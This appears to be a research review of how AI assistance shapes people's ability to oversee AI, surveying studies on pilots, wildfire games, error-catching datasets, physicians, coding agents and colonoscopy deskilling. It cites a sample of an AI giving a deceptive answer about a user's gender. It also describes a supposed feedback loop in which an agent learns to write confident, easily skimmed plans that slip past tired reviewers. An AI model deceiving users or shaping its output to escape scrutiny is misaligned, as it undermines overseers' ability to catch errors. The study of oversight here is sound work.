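Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant (6 compared with 1, p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The right-hand column is a stricter measure of catching the error, because a few pilots avoided Hanover for unrelated reasons, such as Berlin being closer. By that measure, pilots with hints alone did little better than those with recommendations alone. Pilots with both hints and recommendations noticed the traffic as often as those with the plain table. With only eight pilots per version, these results suggest a pattern at most.

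The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had both set the AI's list aside and reasoned for themselves.

Recommendations did not clearly lead to faster decisions than hints, either. After an engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations than with the plain table, 99 seconds sooner with hints, and 119 seconds sooner with both. The three AI versions did not differ significantly. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both decided about 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this result was only borderline (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca as the place to land in an emergency, so the recommendation just confirmed their plan, while those with recommendations alone had to check it from scratch.

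In interviews, 17 of the pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the most useful thing about the system was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided.

### Narrowing the choice

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) tests a compromise in which the AI removes the options it rates as poor and the person must choose from the rest. The 1,600 participants fought simulated wildfires on a grid of 100 tiles, picking one burning tile to put out at each step.

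The AI scored each burning tile from 0 to 1 and let the player choose any tile whose score was within a margin, ε, of the best score. If five tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.92, 0.6 and 0, the player can choose among the top three when ε = 0.1. When ε = 0, the AI has effectively decided, and when ε = 1, the player can pick any of the five. The AI also added a small random boost to the scores other than the best, which made the best value of ε easier to find.

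To set the margin, the researchers designed a search that tries values across the whole range, discards the regions that do badly, and tests more values in the rest. The best margins were around 0.1. With these margins, players scored about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2% better than the AI playing alone. Even the 2% gain is notable because people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone.

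The AI's list may omit the right action, in which case the overseer can't choose it. If the coding agent offers the engineer only "delete the table now" and "back up the table, then delete it", tonight's invoices fail either way, because the agent left out "move the billing job first". Suppose the agent's top choice is wrong in 100 cases and a right action is on its list in 60 of them. The engineer can then catch at most 60% of these errors, however much she knows. Straitouri and colleagues choose the margin that gives the best average result, but that margin could be too narrow for rare errors unless the scoring penalizes those errors heavily enough. They acknowledge that their method would need to account for safety before anyone used it for high-stakes decisions.

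### Who benefits, and when

People need more knowledge of their own to use less specific advice from an AI. For expert chess players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals, the only effect size Poulidis and colleagues give in their summary of the study. Less experienced players gained less from attention signals. Similarly, an engineer who once repaired the billing job may only need to be told to look at step 4 again, but a new colleague could study that step for an hour and find nothing wrong.

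Szőcs and colleagues suggest that beginners may gain more from global advice because it helps them form a picture of the problem, but they did not compare people of different skill levels. Their idea is compatible with the chess result, since an attention signal, unlike a global suggestion, contains almost no information.

Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when there is no time to think, such as just before two aircraft collide. The pilot study suggests that this applies mainly to emergencies nobody could prepare for. Pilots who had followed the situation throughout the flight had done much of their thinking in advance. But their preparation helped little when Hamburg closed, because they had been preparing for an urgent landing.

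The value of high-level advice also depends on the tasks a person faces later. If the engineer's future migrations are nearly identical to the ones her agent has guided her through, precise steps may help her as much as general rules. General rules seem more useful if the migrations vary somewhat, and she may find neither helpful if the system is entirely different.

### Few tests of oversight

These experiments mostly measured how well people did a task, not how many of an AI's mistakes they caught.

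| Experiment | Performance with advice | Performance alone afterwards | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess | Yes | Only later in the same game | No |
| Electric car | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitchen | Yes | No | No |
| Airline pilots | Yes | No | One flawed recommendation, shown to half the pilots |
| Wildfires | Yes | No | No |

The chess, car and kitchen advice was good, so participants had few or no errors to catch. The AIs in the squares and wildfire games did make poor suggestions, but the researchers did not report how often people got those cases right. Participants were also trying to score well at a game, whereas an overseer has to decide whether somebody else's proposal is sound.

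A driver who has learned to plan her own charging stops might still follow a wrong instruction to charge 20%, like the students who gave up turns they had learned. A small change to the electric car game could test this. One group would practise with precise advice and the other with broad advice. Both would then get exact recommendations, some of them wrong, and the researchers would count how many wrong ones each group rejected in favour of a better charge. If the broad-advice group caught more, that would be direct evidence that high-level advice makes people better overseers.

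## Does AI help make overseers better or worse at correcting AI?

To test whether AI help makes people better overseers, Shi and colleagues compared how many of a model's errors people corrected with and without it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions from what they describe as the largest known set of safety-related questions of its kind.

The questions come from eight datasets that resemble oversight work. In one, raters read a conversation and decide whether the AI's final message is deceptive. In another, they decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Others involve spotting suspicious behaviour in records of an agent's work, choosing the chatbot reply that a user preferred, or checking facts. The researchers left out tasks that models had nearly mastered, since people can correct an AI only where it makes mistakes.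 Three people answered each question without help, and three others did so with each kind of help. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

With the first kind of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason in its favour, and then gave their own answer. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters would not simply pick the first or the most confident one. In the database case, the engineer might see "delete the old table now", "back it up and then delete it" and "move the billing job first".

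With the second kind of assistance, Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into subtasks. It answered each subtask several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest for the raters. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review. For example, an engineer might see "Have all the records reached the new table?" answered "Yes" and "Does any program still read the old one?" left blank.

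A list of candidates is more like several competing directives than an overview, and the subtasks break a question into parts but come with many of the conclusions already drawn. So the study can't show whether people would catch more errors with an overview of the situation that suggested no answers.

### Opportunity and risk

Two equally accurate judges may be very useful to each other or no use at all, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

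opportunity = P(person right and AI wrong)

risk = P(person wrong and AI right)

Opportunity is the share of all questions on which the person's answer would correct the AI's. Risk is the share on which the person's wrong answer would replace the AI's correct one. Opportunity equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the catch rate (the share of those errors that people catch), so opportunity shrinks if the catch rate falls.

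Without help, the groups of raters got 62.5% of the questions right, and Sonnet got 65.3% right on its own:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would score 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7), well above either alone. This gain is possible only because people and Sonnet made some different mistakes.

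People complemented a model better than a second model did. On the held-out test questions, choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Gemini gave it would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for doing the same with Sonnet and people. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. For example, on one set of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted.

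### A steady average with fewer errors caught

Both kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Right where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Right where the model was wrong (catch rate) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

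The formula for overall accuracy explains how the catch rate could fall so far while the average hardly moved. With the candidate answers, people gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet got right, and lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

In 1,000 such questions, people with the candidates would correctly answer about 48 more of the questions Sonnet got right, but would catch about 56 fewer of its errors. With the subtasks, the gain was 7.3 points and the loss was 5.3, so the average rose by 2 points.

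The help also reduced the possible gain from combining people's answers with the model's. With the candidates, that gain fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even choosing perfectly between the two answers would score about 72% instead of 78%.

Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. People rejected 89.7% of the unsafe robot plans that were spelled out in detail when they had no help, 81.2% with the candidates, and 84.9% with the subtasks. With help, they also approved more of the safe plans, so a company would have to decide whether fewer needless rejections were worth the extra unsafe approvals.

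The effects varied between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. The candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of hard factual questions, probably partly because the model that produced the candidates could not search the web.

### How raters used the help

When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Random guessing would have done better, since both datasets have only two possible answers.

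Raters could not see which candidate the model preferred, but the reasons may have revealed it. In one conversation, an AI told a user that their demographic was less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. When the AI was then asked about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The dataset counts this reply as deceptive, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. Sonnet's preferred candidate described the reply as truthful. Its other candidate gave the correct reading but introduced it with "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw both candidates chose the wrong answer.

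The subtasks often left raters with little to work out. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers one small piece at a time. Some raters also spent much longer on the questions, but large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

Small pre-filled answers can each be correct and still lead to a wrong conclusion. In one example, raters chose between two replies to a user who had asked about harmful effects of music on hormones. One reply ended by asking whether the effects resembled something in a movie the user had watched. Gemini's subtasks included a note that the user's message did not mention a movie, so the reference was irrelevant or made up. All three raters with subtasks rejected that reply, but the user and all three raters without help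 had preferred it. The user and the chatbot had probably discussed the movie earlier, in a part of the conversation that neither Gemini nor the raters could see. That missing part is similar to the billing job that is missing from both the agent's plan and its diagram.

Subtasks can also mislead people when the model's final answer is right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was 24 years after one person's and 60 years after another's. Gemini answered correctly, but the three raters saw only its subtasks. Each rater relied on a different pre-filled fact and chose a different wrong director.

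### How firm the result is

Shi and colleagues say their results compare conditions but do not prove that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people answering the household-robot questions without help, compared with 43 who had subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, the help would look worse than it is.

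Averaged across the eight datasets, individual raters' accuracy on questions the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with candidates (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 15.8) and 10.8 points lower with subtasks (8.0 to 13.7). These intervals account for random variation in which questions the researchers used, but not in which people took part.

The two methods can't be compared fairly because one used Sonnet and the other Gemini. To judge whether the model was wrong, the researchers used answers it gave separately, which could differ from the advice a particular rater saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the model could search the web for these separate answers but not when it helped raters.

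Errors in processing the answers can also create a false result. On the cultural questions, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from people without help because those answers were typed in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from people with subtasks, whose screens controlled the format. Before the researchers corrected this error, it accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset.

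Still, the catch rate fell by a similar amount with two methods and two models. This is good evidence that suggested answers can reduce how often people correct an AI, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Help that did not reduce the catch rate

Both methods come from an earlier study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which found a milder version of the same problem. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The help therefore had no clear effect on how often people caught the model's errors.

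Xu and colleagues also noticed that people favoured the first answer on the list even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidate answers to prevent this, but raters still mostly chose the model's top answer, as the deception questions show.

Subtasks failed in the earlier study when the model divided up the wrong question. Asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about the gardening advice. People answered them without considering whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, and their accuracy on deception questions did not improve. An engineer could similarly check every detail of how the agent copied the customer records without asking who still needs the old table.

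Jain and colleagues found a more encouraging result. They tested nine kinds of help with fact-checking against no help, using 280 sentences on which their AI had low confidence. Showing people only the web searches and quotations the AI had found was the only kind of help that made them right more often where the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and no less often where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

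Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered the rate at which they caught its errors. Showing people two opposing arguments, a short form of debate, neither helped nor hurt.

Even so, a list of quotations does not show how the parts of a situation fit together, as an overview would. Jain also helped lead the studies by Shi and Xu, so the three studies are not fully independent.

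The benefit did not last as raters improved. In a later round with the same pool of people, accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. One explanation is that practised raters could find the evidence themselves and made more correct judgements that the AI's output could overturn.

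### Letting a system choose whom to believe

If AI help makes people repeat a model's errors, a company could instead collect answers from the people and the model separately and choose between them. Jain and colleagues did this by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the majority verdict of several people otherwise. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people saw the evidence. The method worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

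Shi and colleagues had much less success. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the system averaged 0.3 points below the better of its two sources. One likely reason comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that on deception questions the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Overseers who review only an AI's low-confidence answers will miss any errors it makes with high confidence.

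### Doctors who judged first

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice, a form of cognitive forcing. This raised the catch rate in the experiment with meals but did not help in a medical trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had scripted its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

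Half the physicians saw the advice before listening. The others listened, recorded their own answer, and could change it after seeing the advice. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so accuracy there is also the share of AI errors the physicians caught. Those who saw the advice first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%. With 24 physicians in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that judging first helped.

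Among the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, first answers did not get measurably less accurate as the AI got worse. So in the last block, some of them must have written down the right answer and then abandoned it instead of overruling the AI. Their confidence in their first answers nevertheless fell from block to block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy may have led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

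Few participants realised that the AI was failing. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned that it had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported this when asked directly about changes. The last block even included an extra clue, because the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording. The AI's decline happened within 40 recordings. A hospital's system might fail more slowly or only for some patients, which could be even harder to notice. But a hospital could also detect a decline by tracking results across thousands of patients, which no single physician can do.

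Feedback may not be enough to correct misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would not. Physicians treated the patients and saw the results. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

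An overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge can still prevent harm by saying so. If the engineer doesn't know what reads the customer table, she can hold step 4 until she finds someone who does. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people rarely admit they don't know once an AI offers an answer.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

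In another experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
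| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it. The payments made people ask the AI less often and decline a little more, but not nearly enough to make up for its errors.

People with the AI also gave fewer right answers in total, so some must have adopted its wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people's average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

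The participants had no particular reason to expect an AI that was nearly always wrong. With a more accurate AI, answering instead of declining would often be sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would decline as rarely then. The questions were also trivial compared with a decision to delete a company's data. But the experiments do reveal a danger for oversight. People may stop reporting that they cannot judge an answer, and a company would then lose a warning it could have acted on.

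### Errors that give no sign

Programmers who supervise a coding agent face a similar problem when its work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and still felt confident.

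Many of them checked the code, but some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much thought. Several had realised this only after something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

### Where people still judge better

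People can contribute most where their judgement is better than the model's, and AI safety research is one such area. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals to test whether models could tell which proposal in each pair experienced safety researchers preferred. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

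These two figures imply that the opportunity, the share of pairs on which a researcher would correct the model, is between 17% and 40%. It is at least 17% because the difference between two judges' accuracy always equals opportunity minus risk, and risk can't be negative. It can't exceed 40% because the model gets only that share wrong. If researchers read the model's verdict first and began to share its mistakes, as the raters in Shi and colleagues' study seem to have done, they would lose some of their advantage over it.

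The comparison depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores, and kept only the preferences the researchers said they held strongly. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experienced researchers, who could all be wrong about which proposal would have led to better research.

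## What remains of people's skill when the AI is taken away?

Experienced safety researchers can correct a model's judgement only while they keep their skills, and newcomers have to develop theirs in a job where AI does much of the work. Testing people without AI can reveal a problem in either group, but a low score could mean that the person never learned the skill, has lost it, or still has it but didn't make the effort to use it.

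### Answers or hints in maths lessons

The closest classroom test of different forms of help took place at a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 pupils four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or AI. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with a chatbot, a guided tutor, or only their books and notes.

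Both tools ran on GPT-4 and looked the same to pupils, but they had different hidden instructions. According to the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the chatbot's instructions contained the problem and a request to help the pupil solve it. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and told it never to give the full solution.

One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. When pupils asked the chatbot for the answer, it usually gave them one. The tutor would ask what they had tried or, if they had not started, what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

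| | Books and notes | Chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as they did. The tutor's hints therefore prevented the harm, but pupils who had them learned no more than pupils with a textbook. Pupils with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

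The tools also differed in accuracy, because only the tutor had the correct solutions. When Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot "What is the answer?", it was right 51% of the time. But its errors probably don't explain the poor exam results. Pupils did worse on practice problems where the chatbot tended to reason incorrectly, but not measurably worse on the matching exam problems. More likely, pupils copied answers without working through them.

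The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered pupils' practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. The pupils knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the arithmetic errors, so they seem not to have checked the chatbot's answers.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that pupils learned less during a session but doesn't show whether they were still behind months later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which tested adults on fractions and reading comprehension, has the same limitation. In the larger fractions experiment, 585 people were given three easy problems to solve alone, then 11 more with or without GPT-5, and finally three without AI. The AI group solved 71% of the last three, and the other group solved 77%.

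Some people may have stopped trying. In an earlier version of the experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%, even though wrong answers carried no penalty. But the rule for excluding people may have left more weak participants in the AI group. In the larger experiment, which corrected this problem, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

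Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% |

This fits the classroom result, but here people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it worked under almost the same conditions as those who had no AI, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. This suggests that the groups differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on the three easy problems were similar. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

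### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial closer to the engineer's job. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

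*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that people who used AI for the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding bugs, a skill engineers need when an agent's code is wrong. The group without AI probably did better on these questions because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

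Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
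| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. The two who let the AI write the code and then asked questions about it scored highest, so using generated code does not have to prevent learning. Spending longer on the tasks did not guarantee learning, since the slowest group had the lowest scores. But these groups are tiny, and the higher scorers may have asked better questions because they were already better programmers.

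Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents than from the assistant in their study. Some participants spent several minutes working out what to ask the assistant, which made them think about the task. An agent that works from a single instruction gives people fewer occasions to think about it.

### Employees who kept what they learned

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers, found that workers kept some of what they had gained from AI. Their company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats, which workers could use, change or ignore. With the AI, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled workers improved the most.

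The AI occasionally broke down for a few minutes or hours, which created an unplanned test of unaided skill. During these outages, workers who were used to the AI still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. Workers were barely faster in outages one month after they got the AI, but clearly faster after three months. The NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* adds that workers who had used the AI continued to outperform those who had never used it.

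The improvement during outages appeared among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start. Those who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster without the AI than before. This gives some support to the use of directives.

In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) suggests that feedback may explain why these workers learned from ready-made answers and the pupils did not. A support worker sends a reply, sees how the customer reacts, and can apply the lesson in the next chat. A pupil who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. He acknowledges that neither study tested this explanation.

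The tasks also differed in how often the same answer could be reused. Half of the support chats were about payroll, taxes or access to accounts, so a worker could use a good reply many times. The answer to the problem about parallel lines, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, solves only that problem. This difference fits Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's model of advice, in which precise advice stays useful when later tasks are nearly identical.

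However, the outage result is about speed, and a worker can finish a chat quickly without solving the customer's problem. Outages were also rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. With the AI running, the most skilled workers' service declined slightly in quality. The study doesn't show whether anyone became better at noticing a bad suggestion.

Other workplace studies are less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin describe one in which AI improved people's writing at work, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote the next piece alone. In another, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. In both cases, people failed to keep a gain, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

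Accountants in a 2018 study had used an automated system, which was not AI, for more than a decade. When their company took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo's account of the study.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what they are. These marks are similar to the attention signals in the chess experiment.

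In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors had it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

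The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. It adds that seasonal changes or differences between the patients could explain the result, because the study was not randomised.

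Critics suggested other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, noted that the endoscopy department had gone through other major changes.

The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports a rate of 25.3%, which is lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. If the AI helped them at all, something else was probably lowering detection, such as heavier workloads or healthier patients. The doctors may also have searched less carefully when the AI was searching too.

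The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
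|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

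Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who gets used to waiting for marks on the screen may keep that habit on days without AI, but lose it once the AI is gone for good. The Norwegian paper cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of knowledge.

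Two smaller studies also suggest no lasting harm. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year Japanese study, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rates after they began using AI, though years of extra practice may have offset any harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than conventionally trained doctors, but it compared only six doctors.

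### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the skills its supervisors need. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Users, who also want to get their own work done, approve one request after another and gradually stop paying attention.

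Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse, though they do not report an observed case. Suppose the engineer is tired and approves two hundred migration plans after a few seconds each. If the agent's developer treats these approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, it may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Such plans are less likely to mention the billing job, and she is more likely to approve them.

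They argue that no single remedy is enough and that both developers and employers have to act. Here are some of their proposals, applied to the engineer:

| Who acts | Proposal | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make people record their own view first | She lists the programs that use the table before she sees step 4 |
| Developer | Group related actions for review | She reviews the whole migration at once, not four separate requests |
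| Developer | Let machines check what they can | The agent must pass a trial run without the table before it asks her |
| Employer | Plant known errors | The company occasionally inserts a harmful step and records whether she stops it |
| Employer | Require breaks and rotate tasks | She spends part of the week on work without the agent |
| Employer | Change the incentives | Her targets reward careful reviews instead of the number of approvals |

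Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could misuse the data to judge employees' performance. Still, planted errors would directly measure how often overseers catch errors, which most of the studies above do not.

Measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors, though. If the engineer catches 12 out of 20, her rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 40%, the company would need nearly 100 planted errors before the change and as many after it. Measuring a whole team's catch rate would be more realistic.

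The classroom and programming trials are good evidence that people learn less when they let AI do the work, which matters most for new overseers. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have is weaker, since it comes mainly from the Polish study and the accountants. The support workers show that AI help doesn't always wear skills down.

None of these studies shows that overseeing an agent erodes the overseer's skill. The pupils, programmers and doctors were using AI to do their own tasks. No one tracked what share of errors people caught as they spent months approving an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports of fading attention and a study of brain activity during essay writing to answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Neither the reports nor the study measures how many errors people miss.

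### Practising without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Aviation offers a precedent. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert about manual flying, which Bastani and colleagues describe as advice to use autopilot as little as possible so that pilots keep the skills they need if it fails. The advice was a precaution, not evidence of how much manual flying pilots need. Flying a plane manually is also a different skill from noticing autopilot errors.

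After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, an average of 34 each in three months. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, this regular unaided work was not enough to prevent the fall. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

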